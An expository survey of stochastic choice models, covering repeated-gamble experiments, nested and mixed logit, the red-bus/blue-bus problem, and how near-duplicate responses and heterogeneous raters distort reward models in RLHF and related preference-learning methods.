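Agranov and Ortoleva argue that neither tastes nor mistakes explain why students switched answers when a question was repeated. A person's mood should not change within seconds, and someone who has just worked out an answer has no reason to work it out again. The response times fit this argument. Students took a median of 7 seconds on a hard question the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat, about as long as they took to choose an obviously better gamble. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the students switched on purpose.

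Students also saw each question one extra time, with the option of paying a token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire, 79% of the students who had switched answers in the back-to-back part said they had done it deliberately, and nobody described it as an accident. Most of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging or spreading risk.

This makes deliberate randomisation a third reading of the noise. Someone who maximises expected utility gains nothing by hedging, since only one round counts and a mixture of two gambles is never worth more than the better one. Hedging can help someone who is unsure how much she dislikes risk and judges each gamble by the most pessimistic of several utility functions, because a mixture can avoid being very bad by any of them. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) contrasts deliberate randomisation with the usual explanations,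 changing preferences and bounded rationality, under which the randomness is involuntary.

Reading the noise as a liking for variety can lead a planner to the same advice as reading it as taste. If a person maximises expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy of her choices because she likes variety, the menu is worth the log of summed exponentials to her, so adding an option never hurts her.

The case for deliberate switching depends on the assumption that shocks stay fixed between back-to-back questions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random-utility model with a new shock for every question would also fit their data. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) defend that kind of explanation, suggesting that the brain computes values with noise and may sample them afresh even when a question is repeated. They attribute the faster answers to repeated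 questions to growing familiarity with the gambles.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found that the gambles in hard questions were also closer in expected value. They differed by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with 15 to 60 tokens in easy questions. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility did little to explain switching once they accounted for a question's difficulty. But with no questions in the middle range, it was hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of expected utility differences using their data.

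The later team filled the gap with a new experiment, in which 103 students in Zurich chose between 37 pairs of gambles, seeing each pair four times spread across the experiment. Although 97% of the students changed their answer to a pair at least once, that figure makes them look more erratic than they were, because in 81% of cases a student gave the same answer all four times. Students switched more often when the two gambles were closer in estimated utility.

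They then tested deliberate mixing directly. For each pair, students chose one of five urns, which gave them the first gamble with probability 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Four repeated choices can produce these proportions, so if students had been switching in order to mix, the urns they picked should have matched their earlier choices, but the two did not match. In a separate experiment with 221 people, participants chose a coin toss that cost money only 4.5% of the times it was available, and 165 never chose it.

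Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when given the chance, but their results make it unlikely that this explains most ordinary inconsistency. The results don't settle whether the remaining noise is taste or error, because a random-utility model with taste shocks drawn anew for each choice also predicts more switching when two options are close in value.

### Do people stand by their reversals?

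If an error is a choice that the chooser would disown, an experimenter can test for errors by showing people their inconsistencies and seeing how they respond. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people whether they wanted certain rules to choose gambles for them. One of the six rules was consistency, which means always making the same choice between the same two gambles. Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They accepted deliberately perverse versions, such as always reversing an earlier choice, only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

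Participants then chose between gambles, and often broke rules they had accepted. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third. These figures combine all six rules, so they don't show how often people would consider a plain reversal a mistake. But participants changed their choices more than three times as often as they gave up the rule, which supports the view that much of the inconsistency is a mistake.

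Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball found a similar pattern with hypothetical retirement investments. They showed 596 Cornell students which of their choices conflicted with standard axioms and let them reconsider. The new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. But people may revise their answers partly because an experimenter has drawn their attention to a principle. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether such violations are mistakes, and notes that the main approaches all involve some form of education or preaching.

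These experiments also leave out much of what econometricians include in the shock. The participant and the analyst both see a complete description of each gamble. A transport survey doesn't record a commuter's bad knee or her dislike of a particular bus driver, and both would still influence her choice if she were asked again. Reversals in the laboratory are evidence about the part of the noise that changes within a person. A planner who treated all the noise in a travel survey as error would count lasting tastes as mistakes.

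## What happens when some options resemble each other?

The softmax rule counts every option separately, even if two are almost the same. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gerard Debreu objected that this leads to implausible predictions. The usual illustration of his objection involves a car, a red bus and a blue bus.

Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit models* assume that the car and the bus take equally long and so have the same utility. Softmax then predicts that the commuter drives half the time. If the bus company paints half its fleet blue and the analyst lists the red bus and the blue bus as separate options, all three options have the same utility, so softmax gives each a third. It therefore predicts that the commuter drives less often, even though only the color of some buses has changed.

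Changing β doesn't help, because it has no effect when utilities are equal. The problem is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the car and the red bus to stay equally likely after the blue bus arrives, since they were equally likely before. But we would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which doubles the odds of the car over the red bus.

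Listing a single bus would solve this example, but most real options are only partly alike. An express bus and a stopping bus have the same seats, smell and traffic jams but different journey times. Counting them as one option ignores that difference, while counting them as two unrelated options repeats the mistake made with the differently painted buses.

### Shared shocks

In a random-utility model, the mistake comes from assuming that the shocks are independent. Rain or a shortage of parking would make both buses more attractive, but the model draws an independent shock for each one. This gives her two chances each morning to find a bus unusually attractive. With Gumbel shocks and equally good buses, adding the second bus doubles the odds that she takes a bus.

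If the two buses always have the same shock, adding the blue bus doesn't make the commuter more likely to take a bus, and the commuter drives half the time. Partly shared shocks give a result between this and the one for independent shocks. The Boltzmann rule has no shocks to correlate, so accounting for similar options requires merging them or changing the formula.

The most common random-utility model with shared shocks is the *nested logit*, which McFadden introduced in 1978. The analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1 that is lower when its members are more alike. With β = 1, the nest as a whole has the value

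I = λ · log Σ exp( u(y) / λ )

where the sum runs over the options y in the nest. The commuter's choice between nests follows the softmax rule applied to these values, and her choice within a nest follows the softmax rule applied to u/λ. An option in a nest of its own has I = u.

If the car and both buses have utility 0, the bus nest has the value λ · log 2, and its exponential is 2^λ. The car's exponential is 1, so

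P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

| λ | Correlation between the two bus shocks | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 48% | 26% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 50% | 25% |

Softmax is the case λ = 1. Each shock still has a Gumbel distribution at every λ. This is consistent with Yellott's theorem, which covers only independent shocks.

A nested logit keeps part of IIA. The odds of the red bus over the blue bus don't depend on whether the car is available. If the commuter could also walk, the odds of walking over driving wouldn't depend on the buses. Adding another bus changes only the odds between a bus and an option outside the bus nest.

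The difference matters most when an analyst predicts where people will go after an option disappears. Suppose a survey finds that half of all commuters drive, a quarter take the train and a quarter take the bus. A softmax model fits these shares exactly, and so does a nested logit that puts the train and the bus in one nest with λ = 0.5. If the train line closes, softmax predicts that two thirds of its passengers will start driving, because drivers outnumber bus passengers two to one. The nested logit predicts that 34% will drive and the rest will take the bus. A planner who uses softmax therefore expects about twice as much extra traffic, and can't tell from the original survey which forecast is right.

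Similarity also affects the expected utility of a menu. If the shocks represent the commuter's tastes, softmax implies that adding the blue bus to a menu with the car and the red bus raises the commuter's expected utility by log 3 − log 2 ≈ 0.41. In a nested logit with λ = 0.5, the gain is 0.19, and it vanishes as λ approaches 0.

Nests can't overlap in the basic nested logit, so it handles a tram poorly if the tram resembles the bus in some ways and the train in others. The *correlated probit* avoids this problem by giving the shocks a joint normal distribution, in which each pair of options has its own correlation. If the shocks have equal variance and only the two buses' shocks are correlated, the commuter drives 33% of the time at a correlation of 0, 42% at 0.75, 45% at 0.9 and 50% at 1. These figures are close to the nested logit's. But with many options the choice probabilities have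 no simple formula, and the number of unknowns grows quickly. With 20 options, the analyst has to estimate 189 variances and correlations, even after fixing the scale.

The same problem arises on a larger scale in models of how drivers choose routes, because many routes across a city share most of their roads. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes a nested model for road networks, in which the size of the shocks varies from one part of the network to another. According to the paper, this model often fits observed routes better than one that assumes IIA at every junction.

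### An experiment with similar paths

Robots that learn from people also face overlapping routes, since an arm can carry a cup along infinitely many slightly different paths. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people treat similar paths as separate options. They asked 80 people online to choose a short path across a grid that avoided an obstacle in the middle. Three people failed an attention check by choosing a path through the obstacle.

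A control group of 40 people chose between a path that went left around the obstacle and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. In this group 41% went left.

The control group's choices imply the utility gap between left and right, so Bobu and colleagues could compute each model's prediction without knowing why people preferred one side. Under the Boltzmann rule, each of the three right-hand paths is as likely relative to the left path as the control group's single right-hand path was. The predicted share for the left is 0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525), or 23%. If people treat the three right-hand paths as one option, the share stays at the control group's 47.5%. A statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction but not the 47.5% prediction.

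The observed 41% lies between the two predictions, but much nearer to 47.5%. A nested logit with the right-hand paths in one nest reproduces it with λ ≈ 0.24, the solution to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.525 × 3^λ) = 0.41. This estimate is very uncertain because, with 37 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%, which is compatible with any λ from 0 to about 0.9.

The test also treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. When sampling error in both groups is included, the data lie about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, slightly short of the usual threshold for rejecting it. The result is therefore in the direction Debreu expected, but it is not strong evidence by itself. Both predictions also wrongly split the right-hand choices evenly, whereas participants favoured one of the three paths.

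### Weighting options by how unusual they are

Bobu and colleagues proposed a replacement for the Boltzmann rule called LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each path's exponential by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) ∝ exp( R(path) ) / Σ s(path, other)

Here R is the path's reward and s is the similarity between two paths. The value of s is highest when the paths have the same features, such as length and distance from the obstacle, and falls towards 0 as their features diverge. The sum runs over all available paths, including the path itself. Bobu and colleagues choose how quickly similarity falls by fitting a smooth curve to the features of a sample of paths.

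To apply the formula to the buses, we set s = 1 for identical options and s = 0 for unrelated ones. If the buses count as identical, each has a sum of 2 and the car has a sum of 1. Each bus then has a weight of 1/2 and the car has a weight of 1, so the commuter drives half the time. If the buses have similarity 0.5, their sums are 1.5 and she drives 43% of the time.

LESS resembles the nested logit in these examples but isn't a random-utility model. Suppose the commuter has a car and a bus, both with utility 0, and the city adds a slower bus with utility −2 and similarity 0.5 to the existing one. The slow bus attracts hardly anyone, but it raises the first bus's similarity sum to 1.5, which lowers its weight. The car's share rises from 50% to 57%, which violates regularity. If the analyst believes that people pick whatever they like best that day, the nested logit is the safer choice.

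Similarity also affects what a robot infers from people's choices. Suppose there are ten nearly identical paths on the right and one on the left, and the robot considers it equally likely that a person gives each right-hand path utility 1 and the left path 0, or the reverse. If she goes right, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 raises the robot's belief that she prefers the right from 50% to only 55%. If she goes left, it raises the belief that she prefers the left to 86%. Treating the ten paths as one option gives 73% in both cases. The Boltzmann rule therefore makes the robot learn too little when the chosen option has many near-duplicates and too much when it has few.

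Bobu and colleagues checked this by simulation. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and tried to recover the known reward with both. Each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated. LESS kept its advantage on its own demonstrations when the robot's model left out two features that affected similarity, although they caution that the advantage could disappear if a missing feature made every path look distinct to the person. The simulations show that the choice of model matters for inference, but the evidence that people behave like LESS still comes from the grid experiment.

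The last tests used a real robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. The arm has too many possible paths to list, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths, and its conclusions may depend on which paths are sampled. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 paths, and measured how much the inferred preferences differed between them.

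When the robot learned from one demonstration of the laptop task, its conclusions were more consistent under LESS for samples of up to 100 paths. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task, but the results for the body task were less clear.

When the robot learned from all twelve people at once, its conclusions were less consistent under LESS than under the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues think this is because at least one of twelve demonstrations is likely to be unusual, and the Boltzmann rule gives unusual demonstrations so much weight that it keeps reaching the same conclusion, which could be wrong. The participants' true preferences were unknown, so these tests measured consistency, not accuracy.

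### Near-duplicate answers from language models

A language model can phrase the same answer in a huge number of ways, so its options include more near-duplicates than a commuter's do. Pitis describes a model choosing between eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax rule gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability and the different answer 9%. This reduces variety but not quality, since the responses are equally good. But if the different answer's utility were higher by 1 and β = 1, it would still appear only 21% of the time. A nested logit with the paraphrases in one nest would give it a probability approaching 73% as λ approaches 0. Pitis knows of no one who has tried nested logit in RLHF.

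The machine makes the choices in Pitis's example, whereas people make them in RLHF. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *RLHF and IIA* that whether near-duplicates corrupt the fitted reward depends on how many responses people see at a time and how developers use their choices.

Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer and 40% want a concise one, and nobody cares which of several detailed answers they get. If people see one of each, 60% choose the detailed answer, and its fitted reward is correctly higher by log(60/40) ≈ 0.41. If they see two detailed answers and a concise one, each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the concise one gets 40%, so the fitted softmax reward is higher for the concise answer by log(40/30) ≈ 0.29. A model trained on this reward learns to give concise answers, even though most people want detailed ones.

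More generally, the fitted reward favours the kind of answer the majority prefers only if the majority is larger than that kind's average share of the responses on mixed menus, which contain both kinds. With pairs, a mixed menu always has one of each, so any majority is enough. With four responses from a model that already gives detailed answers 80% of the time, a majority that prefers detail has to exceed 66%. If it is only 60%, the fitted reward favours the less detailed answers. This failure is more likely when the model already tends to give people what they want, because the menu then has more similar answers, which split the majority's choices.

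Xu and colleagues also showed this with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 gave more information. GPT-4 also simulated the human raters, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%.

Raters chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time, both in pairs with one response from each and in sets of four with three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on the pairs matched the raters' choices on about 70% of new pairs. One trained on the sets of four matched fewer than half and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

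The experiment used one question, simulated raters and deliberately lopsided menus, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. With two answers from each system, softmax would have ranked them correctly.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have flaws of its own. The obvious conversion, which records the chosen response as beating each rejected one, would not have fixed their example. In every ten choices, the seven for GPT-4 would count as seven wins over GPT-3.5, but the three for GPT-3.5 would count as nine wins over GPT-4. To get the right ranking, developers would have to count only one comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 per question, which requires knowing which responses are alike.

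The same failure affects *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. DPO works with pairs of responses and can fail with three or more. Newer methods also use larger sets. For example, *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses the multinomial logit to train language models on choices among several responses, so near-duplicates among those responses could distort the training in the same way.

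Two less common methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* and *sequence likelihood calibration* use the model's probability of giving a response as that response's score. Suppose people prefer a detailed answer to a concise one 60% of the time, and there are 10 ways to write a detailed answer. Inclusive learning then makes each detailed answer 1.5 times as probable as each concise one. If there are also 10 ways to write a concise answer, the model gives detailed answers 60% of the time, as intended. If there are 100, it gives them only 13% of the time.

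Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect these two methods to favour long answers even when most people prefer a short one.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that near-duplicates can distort a reward model even when it is trained on pairwise comparisons, if the raters disagree with each other. They explain that the usual fitting method ranks responses by their average win rate against all the other responses in the data. Suppose there are three descriptions of Paris, about art, food and romance. Seventy percent of raters rank them art, food, romance, and the rest rank them food, romance, art. Art wins 70% of its comparisons and food wins 65%, so art comes first. If someone adds a near-copy of the romance text, art still wins 70%, but food now wins 77% and comes first, although no rater's preferences have changed.

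Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response based on how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then share a weight, much as similar paths do in LESS. They tested this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of rater. Adding near-copies changed the topic that the standard method rewarded most from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. They note that this one example doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

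### Why pairs can't reveal similarity

Developers could avoid weighting by hand if they could estimate from people's choices which options are alike. Pairwise comparisons protect reward models from split votes, but they can't be used to estimate these similarities. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that for a correlated probit with at least three options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair, so collecting more pairs can't distinguish them.

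If the car, the red bus and the blue bus all have the same average utility, people choose each option in any pair half the time, whatever the correlation between the buses, because the difference between two normal shocks is symmetric around 0. But when people choose from all three, we can infer the correlation from the car's share, which ranges from 33% if the buses are unrelated to 50% if they are identical.

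Unequal averages don't help, because the pairs provide too few numbers to determine the model's unknowns. Each pair provides one number, the gap in average utility divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the shocks. Three options provide three such numbers, but the model has four unknowns that affect choices, two for the averages and two for the variances and correlations. With n options, there are n − 2 fewer numbers than unknowns.

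Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that adding best-of-three choices to pairwise choices is enough to determine the averages and correlations of three options' utilities, up to the choice of scale and origin. The probability that someone picks the red bus over the blue bus, minus the probability that she picks the red bus from all three options, is the probability that she ranks the car first, the red bus second and the blue bus third. The probabilities of the six possible rankings determine the averages and correlations. For larger sets, overlapping triples connect the results.

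They also give an estimation method that needs data roughly in proportion to the square of the number of options, and prove that no method can improve much on that growth rate. The guarantee requires far more data when some rankings are rare. Halving the probability of the rarest ranking multiplies the required number of choices by about 17 million. This is a worst-case bound, and the method may need far less data in practice.

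To test how much correlations help, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model a person's ranking of four items and measured how well it predicted which of two other items the person would prefer. The logit can't use the ranking because its shocks are independent, so liking one item provides no information about liking another. In artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, the logit and a probit trained on pairs were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time.

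The gains were much smaller with real ratings of sushi, jokes and films. The probit trained on triples beat the one trained on pairs in every comparison, by one to five percentage points, but it did little better than the logit. Its clearest advantage over the logit was 68% against 66%, on the one data set in which every person had ranked every item. The two tied at 61% on the jokes, and also tied on most of the film data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in average popularity, which the logit can already capture.

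The correlations made more difference in deciding what to offer. For a menu of the best two kinds of sushi, the logit selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular. The probit trained on triples replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which some people love and others hate, and which tends to appeal to people who don't care for tuna. More people in the test data found their favourite on the probit's menu.

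## What happens when the choosers have different tastes?

People who love sea urchin and people who hate it can't share one set of utilities, so a softmax rule fitted to both groups treats their disagreement as noise. A *mixed logit* gives each person her own *taste weights*, which set how much each attribute of an option, such as its price or travel time, adds to her utility. Each person follows the softmax rule for her own utilities, and the population's choice probabilities are the average of everyone's:

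P(x from menu M) = ∫ [ exp(w · a(x)) / Σ exp(w · a(y)) ] dG(w)

Here a(x) lists the attributes of option x, and w · a(x) multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds the results. The sum over y includes every option on the menu, and G is the distribution of weights in the population. The formula has no β because larger weights have the same effect as a larger β.

A mixed logit is a random-utility model, since each person still maximises her systematic utility plus a Gumbel shock. The weights in that utility can follow a continuous distribution such as the normal, or take only a few values, so that the population consists of a few types. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, credit the model's introduction in 1980 to Boyd and Mellman and to Cardell and Dunbar.

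The integral usually has no simple formula, so a computer draws many sets of weights from G, applies the softmax rule to each and averages the results. The analyst must choose the shape of G. A normal distribution for the weight on price, for example, implies that some people like paying more, so analysts often use a distribution that stays on one side of zero. *MixDPO* (2026), which uses mixed logit to train language models on people's preferences, notes that richer distributions describe behaviour better but are harder to interpret, compute and estimate.

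### Averaging softmax rules

An average of softmax rules is generally not a softmax rule. Suppose half of a city's commuters are drivers, who get utility 2 from the car and 0 from each of the train and bus, and half are riders, who get 2 from each of the train and bus and 0 from the car. With β = 1, they choose as follows before and after the bus line closes.

| | Car | Train | Bus | Car, no bus | Train, no bus |
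|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 79% | 11% | 11% | 88% | 12% |
| Riders | 6% | 47% | 47% | 12% | 88% |
| Whole city | 43% | 29% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| One softmax fitted to the city's first three shares | 43% | 29% | 29% | 60% | 40% |

Each group satisfies IIA, but the city as a whole doesn't. Its odds of car over train fall from 1.48 to 1.00 when the bus disappears, because 81% of the bus passengers were riders, who mostly switch to the train. Under the single softmax, bus passengers have the same tastes as everyone else, so too many of them switch to the car. This pattern doesn't require a nest for the train and the bus, because a shared taste for public transport has the same effect as a shared shock.

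The problem also appears with pairwise choices, even when everybody agrees on the ranking. Suppose half the commuters choose by softmax, with utilities of 6, 3 and 0 for the train, car and bus, and the other half choose at random. The population picks the train over the car 73% of the time, the car over the bus 73% of the time, and the train over the bus 75% of the time. Under a single softmax, the first two figures would imply 88% for the third. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of such models.

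### What mixed logit can approximate

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can match the choice probabilities of any random-utility model that meets some mild conditions, to within any chosen margin of error on every menu. The number of options in a menu must have an upper limit, and the options must differ in their observed attributes, which can include brand names. Attributes and personal characteristics must stay within bounded ranges, and utility must be a bounded, continuous function of them, so that similar people have similar preferences. Exact ties must have probability zero.

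The proof approximates the true utility function by a polynomial with random coefficients, then adds Gumbel shocks so small that they rarely change which option comes first. In the red and blue bus example, suppose the options are otherwise equal, and half the commuters put a weight of +w on an option being a bus while the other half put −w. At w = 0 this is the softmax rule, and commuters overall drive 33% of the time. At w = 3 they drive 47% of the time, and as w grows the figure approaches 50%, with 25% for each bus, because the weights become so large that the independent shocks affect only the choice between the two buses.

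McFadden and Train point out that their theorem doesn't give the number of terms the polynomial needs or the distribution of weights to use, and that the data may not be enough to estimate the model whose existence it proves. They also cite simulations in which fairly simple distributions captured quite complex differences in taste.

The theorem lets the analyst construct new attributes from the observed ones, such as squares and products. Many applied studies instead use the original attributes, with a fixed value for each option and a random weight on each attribute. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives the exact condition under which such a model can approximate every random-utility model on a given finite set of options. The options' attribute lists must be *affinely independent*, which in practice means that the number of attributes must be at least the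 number of options minus one.

Three trains that leave at 7:00, 8:00 and 9:00 fail the condition if departure time is their only attribute. Apart from the shocks, each person's utility for a train is the train's fixed value plus her weight times the departure time. The 8:00 train's utility therefore differs from the average of the other two by the same amount for everyone. If it is above that average, nobody ranks the 8:00 last, and if it is below, nobody ranks it first. No distribution of weights can closely reproduce a city in which half the commuters rank the 8:00 first because it suits their office hours and half rank it last because it is crowded. Adding the square of the departure time as a second attribute solves the problem.

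The paper applies the condition to data on DVD sales, with four options and two attributes. The usual model could not closely approximate half of the possible rankings. In one hypothetical market, half the customers rank the products 3, 4, 1, 2, a quarter rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, and a quarter rank them 2, 4, 3, 1, where 4 means buying nothing. A shop has to drop product 1 or product 2. Dropping 1 loses no customers, because those who wanted it buy 3 instead, while dropping 2 loses the quarter whose next choice is to buy nothing. The model can't predict a large shift from 1 to 3, so a shop that relies on it may drop 2.

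### Why one choice per person is not enough

Observing each person's choice twice helps separate lasting tastes from noise, as it did with the repeated gambles. After the bus line closes, half the city drives, which would also happen if everyone were identical and tossed a coin each morning. But 79% of the drivers and riders make the same choice on two days, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

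To use this information, the analyst multiplies the softmax probabilities of all of one person's choices for each possible set of weights, then averages the products over the weights. For two drives this gives (0.88² + 0.12²) / 2 ≈ 0.40. Averaging before multiplying gives 0.25, because it treats the two drives as choices by different people.

Choices from different menus can also give information about tastes, as the bus closure did, but less directly. *A Monte Carlo analysis to explore the effect of data richness* found in simulations that mixed logit reproduced differences in taste better when each person made more than one choice, and that sample size then mattered much less. The options also need to differ enough. In the simulations, the spread of the weights was hard to estimate when travel times were nearly the same across options.

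The standard method assumes that a person's weights stay the same from one choice to the next. Hess and Rose question this assumption and extend the model so that tastes vary both between people and within one person. This makes estimation harder, because a weight that changes between choices is difficult to tell from a shock. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, found that recovering the right pattern of variation takes larger samples than researchers commonly assume, especially when tastes vary within a person.

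A better fit to repeated choices doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Someone who drove yesterday has a 79% chance of driving today, and a mixed logit fits a series of choices better because it accounts for this. But for a stranger, whose earlier choices are unknown, it forecasts a 50% chance of driving with this menu, the same as a single softmax. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) describes the standard measure of fit as a score for forecasts that are conditional on what is known about a person. *Flexibility without foresight* (2025) concludes that the extra fit reliably helps only when the analyst predicts further choices by people already in the sample, which is fairly rare. The bus closure shows that different tastes can still matter for forecasts about a new menu.

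### Fitting one softmax to everyone

Developers who use RLHF usually do the opposite of mixed logit. They pool the comparisons of many raters and fit one reward to each response. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show what can go wrong with two types of user. Let 70% of users value a response at +1 and 30% at −10, while everyone gives the alternative 0. The first type chooses the response 73% of the time and the second type almost never, so the population chooses it

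0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 ≈ 51.2%

of the time. The fitted utility is log(0.512 / 0.488) ≈ 0.05, slightly positive. The average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the fitted reward favours a response that makes the population much worse off on average.

The error grows with the strength of the minority's dislike.

| Minority's utility | How often the population chooses the response | Fitted utility | Average utility |
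|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| −3 | 52.6% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| −10 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| −100 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −29.3 |

Someone who values the response at −3 already rejects it 95% of the time. If she valued it at −100, she could reject it at most 100% of the time, so her answers would barely change even though her loss would be more than thirty times as large.

Aouad and colleagues derive a more general version for rewards that are a weighted sum of attributes, when the differences between the two responses in a pair follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit is then proportional to a weighted average of users' tastes. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is her probability of choosing the first response, so hesitant users get more weight than confident ones. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an indifferent user, about 0.05 for one who chooses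 the same way 95% of the time, and close to zero for one who is nearly certain.

In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a user's influence on the fit is her weight multiplied by the strength of her tastes. For very strong tastes, the weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength, so her influence levels off. This effect is milder than their claim that users with extremely strong tastes end up being ignored. If the attributes vary independently with variance 1, a user whose taste vector has length 1 has an influence of 0.21, and one whose tastes are ten times as strong has an influence of 0.39. In an average of utilities, the second user would count ten times as much as the first.

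This assumes that every user has the same amount of noise. The minority would make the same choices if their utility were −1 and their β were 10, meaning they disliked the response only as much as the majority likes it but answered far more carefully. The average utility would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the pooled fit would have the right sign. So whether pooling is unfair to the minority depends on whether their confident answers reflect strong preferences or careful reading, and we can't tell which from comparisons.

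### Pooled rewards rank by Borda count

The pooled fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the data, also called the *Borda count*, so near-copies could distort the rewards for descriptions of Paris. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this ranking holds when comparisons of randomly drawn pairs are unlimited and each response has its own reward.

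Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate under the softmax rule, averaged over its opponents, equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted average rises with the response's reward, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. They trace this equality to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. He and several later authors assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the choices, but the proof doesn't need that assumption.

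The name comes from a voting rule, which Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think this result fails to respect the majority. But the rankings don't show how strongly people feel, and if the two who rank blue last hate it, red could have the higher average utility.

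Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support, and critics object that this favours bland answers. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three equally common types of reader.

| Reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

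The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, because types A and C prefer it to the short one and types B and C prefer it to the long one. The pooled reward ranks it first by a tiny margin.

Even without near-copies, the ranking can change with how often each response appears in the comparisons. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user rate three responses, and the second response has the highest average utility. The pooled reward ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. More data wouldn't help, because the ranking depends on the mix of responses each one is compared with. They found the same sensitivity in an American survey of 5,101 people about buying electric vehicles, where a moderate change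 in how often each answer appeared changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooled rewards rank responses by average utility if each response's utility varies across raters independently and with the same distribution, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Random-utility models with independent, identically distributed taste shocks meet this condition, so the shocks don't have to be Gumbel. The condition fails when people disagree more about some responses than others. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. Pooling their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, although the information matters a great deal to the students who need it.

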